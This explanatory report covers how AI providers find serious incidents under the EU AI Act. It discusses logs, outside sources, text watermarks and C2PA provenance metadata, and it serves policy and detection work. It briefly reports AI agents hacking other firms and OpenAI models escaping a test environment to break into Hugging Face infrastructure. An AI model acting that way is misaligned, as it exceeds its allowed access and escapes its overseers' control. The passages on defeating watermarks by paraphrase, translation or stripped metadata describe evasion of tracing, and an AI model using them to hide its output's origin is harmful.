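# How AI companies find out that their model was involved in a serious incident: watermarks, logs and outside sources

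## What counts as a serious incident, and what a provider must do to find one

A general-purpose AI model can handle many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many kinds of product. The model's provider is the company that develops it and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that builds its own product on another company's model is a downstream provider. Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of the most advanced models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission. A serious incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributes to a death or some other grave harm. Providers often have no obvious way of finding out that one has happened.

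A provider sees requests and answers, but not what people do with the answers. Suppose somebody asks for a script and the model writes one. The script then runs on a computer the provider has no access to, maybe weeks later, and the person who loses their files has no hint of where it came from. Usually nobody sees both the request and the damage. If the request comes through a downstream provider's product, the model's provider sees even less, because it may know only which business sent the request and not which person typed it.

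Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine safety-critical industries in the United States collect incident reports. They argue that wide coverage matters most where many parties each hold a piece of the information. For example, by one estimate they cite, 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reach the reporting systems of the US aviation regulator. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that had already come in from elsewhere. Bird strikes are relatively easy to identify because they tend to leave a dead bird, whereas text from a language model may leave no evidence as distinctive.

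Wei and Heim also list harms that general-purpose AI has already contributed to, including a $25.6 million scam, the planning of attacks with explosives, and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. The company that lost its code presumably knew which tool it had been using and could complain to the provider, but people hurt by an explosion have no particular reason to contact an AI company.

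### The definition

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, the term covers both an incident and a "malfunctioning" of an AI system, provided that it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
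- a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or to the environment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change this definition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

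The definition includes harm that an AI leads to indirectly, so the AI need not be the main cause, or even close to it. A provider therefore has to look for any direct or indirect contribution by its model. The definition also covers both incidents and malfunctions, and Article 3 does not separately define a plain "incident". A model that answers a poisoner's question clearly and correctly has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, but a death that follows could still fall under the definition.

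The definition refers to AI *systems*, while the reporting duty discussed here applies to providers of *models*. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and a model is the component that produces its outputs. The harm therefore happens through a system, quite possibly another company's, and the model's provider has to find out about it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers already disagree about how far the Act reaches in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms.

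The glossary of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses do not start a reporting deadline under the Code, but a provider includes data on them when it reports a related serious incident. A near miss can also be grounds for updating the risk report on the model that the provider has to give the authorities. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and actual harms, which is common in safety research but broader than the legal usage.

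### Which providers have the duty

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible measures to correct them (copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A company that waits for others to bring incidents to its attention has failed to keep track of them, even if it then reports them well.

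"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it based on criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it places the model on the EU market.

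These rules apply to few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also warns that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The great majority of AI companies, including most downstream providers, have no duty under Article 55 to look for serious incidents.

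Some model providers will also have a different reporting duty under Article 73 of the Act, which requires serious incident reports about high-risk AI *systems*. People often confuse the two regimes, but the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly leaves out the duty of model providers. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own model, and the office will also receive serious incident reports from those companies. A company that makes both the model and the product may therefore report to the AI Office both as a model provider and as a system provider.

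Providers of new models have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after enforcement powers began, and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

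### Measure 9.1, line by line

Article 55 requires providers to keep track of incidents but does not specify how. Providers can follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incidents. Meta is not on the list of signatories. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it.

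Measure 9.1 sets out the methods for finding incidents. The wording below follows Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web copy of the official text.

In the first line, signatories promise that they "will consider" the example methods of Measure 3.5 as ways of tracking serious incidents. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring a model between its release and its retirement, and gives eleven examples of how to do that. Five involve asking people: collecting user feedback, running (possibly anonymous) reporting channels, offering incident forms, paying bug bounties, and talking regularly with those affected. Two others involve outside research, through community evaluations and support for scientific study of the model. A provider can also monitor software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of use, or gather information about breaches of its usage rules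 and their consequences. The provider is well placed to carry out the remaining two, which are monitoring aspects of the model hidden from outsiders, such as its private reasoning, and applying "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques" to the model's inputs and outputs.

The logs in that last example are the provider's stored records of requests, outputs and technical details such as time and account. The Code also lists watermarks, metadata and other provenance techniques as tools for finding incidents. A watermark is a hidden pattern in an output that a detector can recognise later, and provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, stating which tool made or edited it. The provider keeps its logs, but a watermark travels with the output and is useful only if someone finds that output and checks it.

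The Code uses a different verb in the second line, where signatories "will" also review outside sources, such as incident databases, research papers, social media posts, and police and press reports.

The third does too. Signatories "will" facilitate reporting by companies that modify the model, downstream providers, users and other third parties, who can report to the signatory itself or to the authorities. Mätzler notes that the AI Office, one of those authorities, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers.

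Put together, the outside sources are the firm commitments, and the technical methods are examples to think about. A signatory has to look at the news and has to make it easy for people to report. It does not have to watermark anything for the purpose of finding incidents. (A separate transparency rule, Article 50(2), applies to systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video, and Orrick gives 2 December 2026 as the date by which older systems must comply.)

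The list of outside sources begins with "such as", not "including", which the Code's glossary uses to introduce a required minimum. A signatory could therefore probably make a case for leaving out one of the sources. The measure also doesn't specify how often the review must happen or which languages or countries it must cover, so reading a few English-language newspapers every morning would be a review of some sort.

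There are also reasons to think that "consider" obliges signatories to give a method serious thought. They agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If they run products on their own model, Measure 3.5 commits them to monitoring the model inside those products, though it leaves the technique open. Under Measure 10.1, they must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that the AI Office can ask for them. A company that considered logging and rejected it should therefore be able to give its reasons, and the AI Office would judge whether they were good enough.

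One plausible explanation for the split is that every signatory can use outside sources, but some don't have logs. A provider that releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, has no record of what people do with their copies, though it can still read police reports.

### What a report has to contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine pieces of information that signatories must track, document and report "to the best of their knowledge". The Commission turned the list into an official form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The list determines what evidence is worth keeping well before anyone fills in the form. The left-hand column of the table summarises the Code's list, and the right-hand column gives its practical consequences.

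| The report must cover | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Times of requests in logs; dates from victims or police |
| The harm and who suffered it | Almost always outside sources |
| The chain of events that led to the harm | Both sides, pieced together |
| The model involved | A record of which model version answered, or a mark in the output |
| Material that sets out the model's involvement | Stored conversations, marked files, chats from a suspect's device |
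| What the provider has done or will do | The provider's own decisions |
| What the provider recommends to the authorities | The provider's own decisions |
| Root cause, with the outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed | Stored inputs and outputs; records from the safeguards |
| Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Statistics that the provider gathered before the incident |

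The first seven items belong in an initial report, which is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The root cause and the patterns can come later.

The root cause analysis is the hardest part, because it must cover the model's outputs, the factors behind them and "the inputs used", which a newspaper article will rarely contain. Unless the user or the police hand over the conversation, the provider needs a copy that it saved before it knew about the incident. A recital to the safety chapter warns that relevant information is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of an incident, and gives this as the reason for setting up tracking beforehand.

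The chapter's recital and its list of contents both presuppose stored records, but Measure 9.1 only asks signatories to consider storing them. If the records are missing, the provider notes in its report that it does not yet have the information. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep, for at least five years, documentation of the relevant information they gathered under the incident commitment. It is hard to read this as a duty to keep every conversation for that long, and other EU law, especially privacy law, would be an obstacle to doing so.

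Providers also have an incentive not to search hard, because a provider that searches harder will find more incidents and then have to report them. The Code addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal comments in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice.

### Noticing, suspecting, establishing

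Identifying an incident involves three steps. The provider has to notice that a harmful event took place, suspect that its model played a part, and then establish that the model was involved, with evidence strong enough for a report.

Suppose an intruder shuts down a water utility. The provider notices the event when it reads the news. Suspicion that a model was involved might come from an investigator who finds a script on the utility's computers that looks AI-written, or from a suspect who tells the police about a chatbot. To establish involvement, the provider might match the script to an output in its logs, or the police might find the whole conversation on the suspect's laptop. The work can stall at any of these points. A provider may follow the news for weeks without connecting the shutdown to its own model. It may also suspect its model but be unable to check, because it deleted the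 records or because the intruder ran a downloaded copy.

The steps do not always come in this order. Sometimes a provider sees an alarming conversation in its own logs first, so it already has the evidence about the model but still has to find out whether anybody got hurt, which a newspaper or a police force could tell it. The order can also depend on where the event begins. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

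The commitments in Measure 9.1 look lopsided across these steps. The stronger commitment covers news, police reports and incident databases, which mainly help providers notice events, and reports from users and downstream providers, which can also raise a suspicion about a particular model. Signatories need only consider logs and watermarks, which are mainly good for establishing involvement. The Code does not demand certainty before a provider reports, though. Once a signatory is aware that its model was involved, it need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

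## Watermarks in generated text and code

The Code of Practice leaves watermarks optional as a way of finding incidents. Several providers watermark their text anyway, because Article 50 of the AI Act requires them to make AI-generated content recognisable to machines. After an incident, the watermark can also help a provider recognise its model's writing, if there is enough text to test.

### How a secret key gets into the choice of words

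A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost certainly not be "sugary". A random number determines whether "overcast" or "grey" comes next, and most readers wouldn't care which.

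Watermarking uses a secret key, in effect a long number, in that random choice. At each step, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce new numbers, which influence which token comes next. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can compute them again later. The software doesn't add anything to the text, such as hidden characters.

To check a passage, a detector recomputes the numbers for each position and tests whether the words match them more often than chance would explain. For the three schemes below, it needs only the key, the text and the rules for splitting text into tokens. It doesn't need the prompt, so it can be used after an incident even if the text is all that was recovered.

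### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the easiest scheme to understand. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma), but its members change from one position to the next. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before computing the probabilities.

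If many words would do, the bonus often tips the choice towards a green one. If only one word would do, the bonus makes little difference. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so far ahead of its rivals that it will nearly always win, even when it is red. (A cruder version of the scheme bans red tokens outright, so the model sometimes can't write "Barack Obama" at all.)

Somebody who writes without knowing the lists should land on green tokens at roughly the rate γ. The detector therefore counts green tokens and computes

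z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

By chance, a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25 would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 green tokens, the excess is 40 and z is about 6.5.

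The usual way to turn z into a probability is to assume that chance results follow a bell curve. For this passage, that gives odds of about 1 in 30 billion that an unmarked text would score so high. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 1 in 1.5 billion. The difference doesn't matter here, but the bell curve understates the chance of a false alarm by a factor of 20. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the z-test wrongly flagged unmarked text more often than its theory predicts.

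Repetition can also mislead the test. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every mention of his full name in a human-written article adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Aaronson's rule

The green list makes some words slightly more likely than they would otherwise be. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different approach that, on average, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

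For each candidate token, the key produces a number u between 0 and 1, and the model gives a probability p. The software picks the token with the largest u^(1/p). Suppose that "overcast" has p = 0.6 and "grey" has p = 0.4, and that the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41, so the software picks "grey".

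Logarithms show that this method chooses each word with the probability the model assigned it. Picking the largest u^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(u)/p. When u is uniformly random, −ln(u)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each one comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. So "overcast" is chosen 60% of the time and "grey" 40%.

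The winning token tends to have a u close to 1, so the detector described in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up −ln(1 − u) over all the tokens in the passage. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens should give a total near 200. Marked text gives a higher total. If the model was certain of the next token, that token won whatever its u was, so on average it contributes no more than a token in unmarked text.

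The guarantee holds only for a single answer. If a provider keeps the same key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, because the same context always leads to the same pick. OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, is meant to limit this. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines ideas from the green list with Aaronson's unbiased sampling and explicitly limits how much randomness the key may use up.

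### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. The method chooses each token through a small tournament among candidates.

The simplest version has one match. The software draws two candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities. The key gives each word a random-looking score, the g-value, and the candidate with the higher score wins. If "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, both candidates are "overcast" 36% of the time and both are "grey" 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% there is one of each, and across many positions each word wins half of those matches. "Overcast" therefore wins 36% + 24% = 60% of the time overall, which equals its original probability.

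At any one position, though, the key fixes which word has the higher score. If that word is "grey", its chance at that position rises from 40% to 64%. These shifts add up over a passage, and a detector can find them by averaging the g-values of the words that appear. Extra rounds strengthen the mark. Matches with more than two entrants strengthen it further but distort the model's probabilities. With three entrants and no ties, "overcast" would win only 57.6% of the time.

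Google tested the undistorted version on live users of its chatbot Gemini. It served watermarked answers to part of the traffic, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the test itself, published only aggregate results and used a version that shouldn't affect the quality of individual answers anyway. The test also did not measure how often a detector could recognise the answers after users had copied and edited them.

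### False alarms at scale

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4. In theory, an unmarked text then has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of being flagged, or about 1 in 33,000, which is very safe when checking a single document.

If a provider scans ten million unmarked documents for its model's work, it should expect about 300 false alarms. If the scan also includes 100 marked documents and the detector catches them all, three out of four alarms will still be false. Published tests of watermarks often use a much looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, which would produce 100,000 false alarms from the same ten million unmarked documents.

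Even the correct detections would mostly be homework, marketing copy and product descriptions, because a watermark doesn't show whether the text did any harm. A detector is therefore much more useful for checking a document that somebody has already connected to an incident than for searching the internet for incidents.

Real false positive rates can also be higher than advertised. Many guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, but a provider picks one key and keeps it. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% wrongly flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that picked one of the bad keys would have a rate ten times as high.

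To measure how much the choice of key affects false positives, the researchers tried 1,000 random keys on collections of 10,000 unmarked texts, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. On ordinary web text, around a tenth of the green-list keys had a rate above 1.5%. Some keys put common word pairs on the green list, so the detector flags human writing more often, whoever wrote it. For textGrain, which the researchers had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, no more than 4.5% of keys exceeded 1.5% on any collection.

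They propose requiring much stronger evidence, by lowering the threshold probability from 1% to 0.0025%. With that threshold, no key exceeded the 1.5% limit. On 1,000-token passages, detection fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list and from 97.8% to 93.4% for a simple version of the SynthID detector. Detection falls more on short passages, which contain less evidence.

### Detection by length

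Every watermarking scheme needs enough text for detection. OpenAI published its results for textGrain in October 2026, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported them. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results beside those of the original green-list test. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words.

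| Scheme and kind of text | Length | Marked passages found | False positive rate aimed for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, news-style text | 200 tokens | 98.4% | 0.003% | Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
| textGrain, psychology | 200 tokens | about 80% | 1% | Rijo |
| textGrain, psychology | 400 tokens | about 95% | 1% | Rijo |
| SynthID-Text, answers to open-ended questions | 200 tokens | 39% | 1% | Nemecek and colleagues |
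| SynthID-Text, answers to open-ended questions | 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1% | Nemecek and colleagues |

These results are not directly comparable. The green-list test used OPT-1.3B, a small older model that probably left more word choices open than current chatbots do, and its scheme distorts the model's probabilities to get a strong signal. The SynthID-Text results come from the undistorted version with a basic detector, and nobody outside Google and Anthropic knows which settings those companies use. But each scheme that researchers tested at two lengths did much better on the longer passages. The undistorted schemes are unlikely to work well on a 150-word scam email and have almost no chance of working on a 20-word text message.

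### Code, forms and commands

The predictability of the text matters as much as its length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. After the first few characters, a human and a model would continue it almost identically. The key therefore has hardly any choices to influence, and forcing an unusual one could break the program.

Even in the news-style test, most of the watermarked passages that the detector missed had left the model few choices of wording, often because it was reproducing memorised text. The detector found the watermark in all of the 375 least predictable passages out of 500.

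Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect on 364 programming problems, with ten solutions to each. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The SynthID-Text detector reached 0.78 and 0.82 for the two models on full-length prose, but only 0.55 and 0.57 on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with the watermark on and off. The samples were also short, with fewer than 1% of those from Gemma reaching 200 tokens.

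Anthropic says that Claude's code generally carries less of a watermark than its other writing, although comments inside the code can carry one. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for text that can be worded more freely.

Forms and tool commands should be at least as difficult to watermark. Most of a completed form is names, dates and fixed phrases. When an AI agent lists the files in a folder or opens a network connection, it issues a command that may be five tokens long, with only one correct spelling. An agent could issue hundreds of such commands during an intrusion without leaving a usable watermark in any of them.

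Unmarked code can also set off the detector. SynthID's more sophisticated detector has no formula for its false positive rate, so its operator has to set the threshold by testing it on unmarked text. Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then ran the detector on unmarked Python code. The false positive rate exceeded the 1.5% limit for all 1,000 keys, and on average the detector wrongly flagged more than a third of the code. They could not confirm that Google or Anthropic use this detector or calibrate it this way. A provider that did would have to treat a positive result on a suspicious script as very weak evidence.

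### After editing, paraphrase or translation

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that their watermark could survive heavy editing. In their example, somebody changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token passage in the way that most weakens the watermark, and z is still about 6.3. The calculation is for the crude version of the scheme, in which every token starts out green.

OpenAI's results for textGrain are much less encouraging, with the detector finding the watermark in only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words had changed. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that watermarks of this type largely survive light edits, become substantially weaker when a second model paraphrases the text, and don't survive translation.

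A translation by Claude also carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word of it. If a person wrote a leaflet in Polish and had Claude translate it into English, the English version could test positive and the Polish original negative. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could end up with an AI signature on press releases that humans had drafted. Proofreading should leave a much weaker trace, since only the words that Claude changed can carry the watermark.

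A positive result is thus evidence that the model handled the text at some stage, but it doesn't show whether the model invented the text or heavily revised it. The difference matters in some incidents, such as when the harm came from the ideas in a document and investigators need to know whether the model supplied them.

### Forged marks, and keys that identify a version or an account

A forged watermark is a mark on text that the provider's model did not generate. Someone might forge one to embarrass a company or to send investigators to the wrong provider. In the usual schemes, the same secret key makes and detects the mark, so publishing the key would let anyone forge the mark. A provider can instead let outsiders submit text to a detector that it runs itself. Nemecek and colleagues note that researchers have also designed schemes with a public key that anyone can use to check a mark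 but not make one.

Attackers may learn something about a watermark even if the key stays secret. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) gives preparing for "watermark stealing" as one reason someone might want to find out whether a model marks its text. A provider that receives a marked document after an incident should therefore search any logs it has for the same text, particularly if nothing else seems to connect the document to its model.

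A serious incident report has to name the model involved, but an ordinary watermark may not identify it. The published SynthID-Text scheme carries no message, and its detector only reports how well a text matches a key. If a provider gave each model version or account its own key, it could test the text against each key to find the match. A "multi-bit" watermark instead encodes a short message, such as a version number or an account identifier. *PURA* (2026) is a recent design of this kind for tracing text to its source.

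Each extra key adds another chance of a false match, so account keys raise the overall risk. With 20 version keys and a threshold of z = 4, an unmarked document has about a 0.06% chance of matching at least one key. With a million account keys at the same threshold, it would match about 30 accounts by chance. The provider would have to raise the threshold to about 5.6 to bring the overall risk down to 1%, which would require longer passages. Account keys would also let the provider trace people's writing back to them wherever they posted it, even though the great majority have done nothing wrong.

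Anthropic states that its watermark and key contain nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders can't check such a statement, because they can't tell whether a company uses one shared key or a separate key for each customer. The researchers argue that an independent auditor would have to inspect Anthropic's key management to rule out separate keys, but they don't claim that Anthropic uses them.

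### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google was the first AI company to watermark generated text. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024) announced the text version, and Google has used it in Gemini's consumer products since that year. Google also publishes a detector for developers who watermark the output of their own models. It classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain, and developers can adjust the thresholds between these results. They can't use it to check text from Gemini without Google's key.

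OpenAI had a working system at about the same time but did not release it. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year by August 2024. The company was divided internally over whether to release them, and some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it marked their text. The official explanation, which a spokesperson gave to TechCrunch (2024), was instead that bad actors might get around the mark and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. OpenAI also worried that, at its scale, even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a lot of text.

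OpenAI's later test results suggest that the technical worries were reasonable, but the legal position had changed. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. By then around 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. This code, which is separate from the Code of Practice that covers serious incidents, accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing some means of detection. The legal duty exempts very short text, as Information Age reported.

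Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, that August. It applies worldwide and users can't switch it off. Anthropic began with new models and then added older ones. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably under some non-default settings. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

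OpenAI followed with a narrower plan on 5 October 2026, saying it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. API customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. This leaves a gap in incident detection for downstream providers' products, where OpenAI already has the least visibility.

Access to the detectors is limited. Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations in the EU, along with some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its detector shows whether a text carries an OpenAI watermark but gives no information about the user or the conversation.

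So police with a suspicious letter can apply to Anthropic for access, but a victim's family generally can't. Investigators may also have to try several companies, because each provider has its own keys and there is no shared detector. A negative result from Anthropic doesn't rule out that Gemini or ChatGPT wrote the letter.

Outsiders without a key can do little to detect a watermark. Desyatirikov tried to establish whether Claude was marking its text. A published test found no mark in any of ten initial set-ups. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 that was absent from two Claude models that were unmarked at the time, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the planned verdict inconclusive. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one developed a pattern of the same size with no refusals, which makes a watermark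 a likelier explanation than the refusals. This testing took thousands of prompts, and an investigator who has only one suspicious document can't repeat it.

### Which incidents a text watermark could reveal

Watermarks are most useful in incidents where long prose has spread beyond the account that produced it. Suppose several people are poisoned after following a 2,000-word guide to a home remedy that spread by email without an author's name. A health regulator with access to the detectors could run the guide through them. A positive result from Anthropic's detector would give the company reason to suspect that Claude was involved and to search its records, even if the text came from another company's health app that runs on Claude. The same check could work on long fraudulent letters, fake reports and propaganda articles, as long as nobody has thoroughly reworded them.

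A watermark is less useful when the conversation itself survives. If the police find a chat about explosives on a suspect's phone, they can usually see which app it was in. The watermark might still help them confirm that the transcript is genuine, or identify which company's model an unfamiliar app used.

In many other incidents there is no suitable text to test. Someone who acts on a chatbot's advice may leave no writing behind. Someone who breaks into a company's computers with AI-written scripts leaves code, and watermark detection in code is close to chance. The intruder's ransom note or extensive comments in the code might be long enough to test, but an agent that deletes a database with a one-line command leaves nothing a watermark detector can test.

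Some text was never watermarked, because it came from an older model, from a product whose developer had left OpenAI's watermark off, or from an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. Whoever runs an open-weight model normally controls the sampling software and so decides whether to mark the text. Dao and colleagues describe a few schemes that build the mark into the model's parameters, where it is harder to disable, but the text watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed are all added during sampling.

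## Watermarks and signed metadata in images, audio and video

A picture has far more room for a hidden mark than a 150-word email, and its file can also carry a signed record of where it came from. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a fake photograph of police arresting a local doctor, then post it on a social network, where other people pass screenshots around. Two weeks later, the doctor complains to the company she thinks is responsible. Her copy may share few bytes with the file the generator produced.

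### The signed record

Many AI companies attach provenance metadata in a format known as C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* is the technical specification, and companies use the same name when they show the records to the public. Each record is a "manifest". For the doctor's picture, the generator would build one roughly like this:

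1. It writes several statements, or assertions. One might state that an AI model created the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and stores it as another assertion. A hash is a short string that comes out completely different if even one byte of the data changes.
3. It writes a claim, which names the software and lists the assertions, each with a hash of its own.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

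The explainer site imgkey describes the list of hashes as the central part of the structure. If somebody edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one listed in the claim. If they then change the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record or the image since. It doesn't prove that the record's statements are true or that the signer is trustworthy, because a fraudster can sign a false record with their own key and the signature will still be valid. image2det, another explainer site, therefore treats "valid but untrusted" as a separate result from "valid and trusted".

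The signature also normally comes from the software, not the person using it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an additional signed statement that ties a named person or organisation to a file. If the doctor somehow had the original file, the manifest could lead her to a company but probably not to whoever typed the prompt. A valid manifest with the company's own signature would give the company very good evidence that its product made the picture.

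### What survives an upload

The manifest is easy to lose. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google DeepMind's image watermark, that metadata often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's manifest.

In 2025, The Washington Post tested what social networks do with these records, using a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which adds C2PA metadata to everything it makes. The Post uploaded the video to eight platforms, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025). Most of the platforms stripped or ignored the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find.

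The news site Indicator has run two larger audits. In 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). In March 2026, it tested the platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

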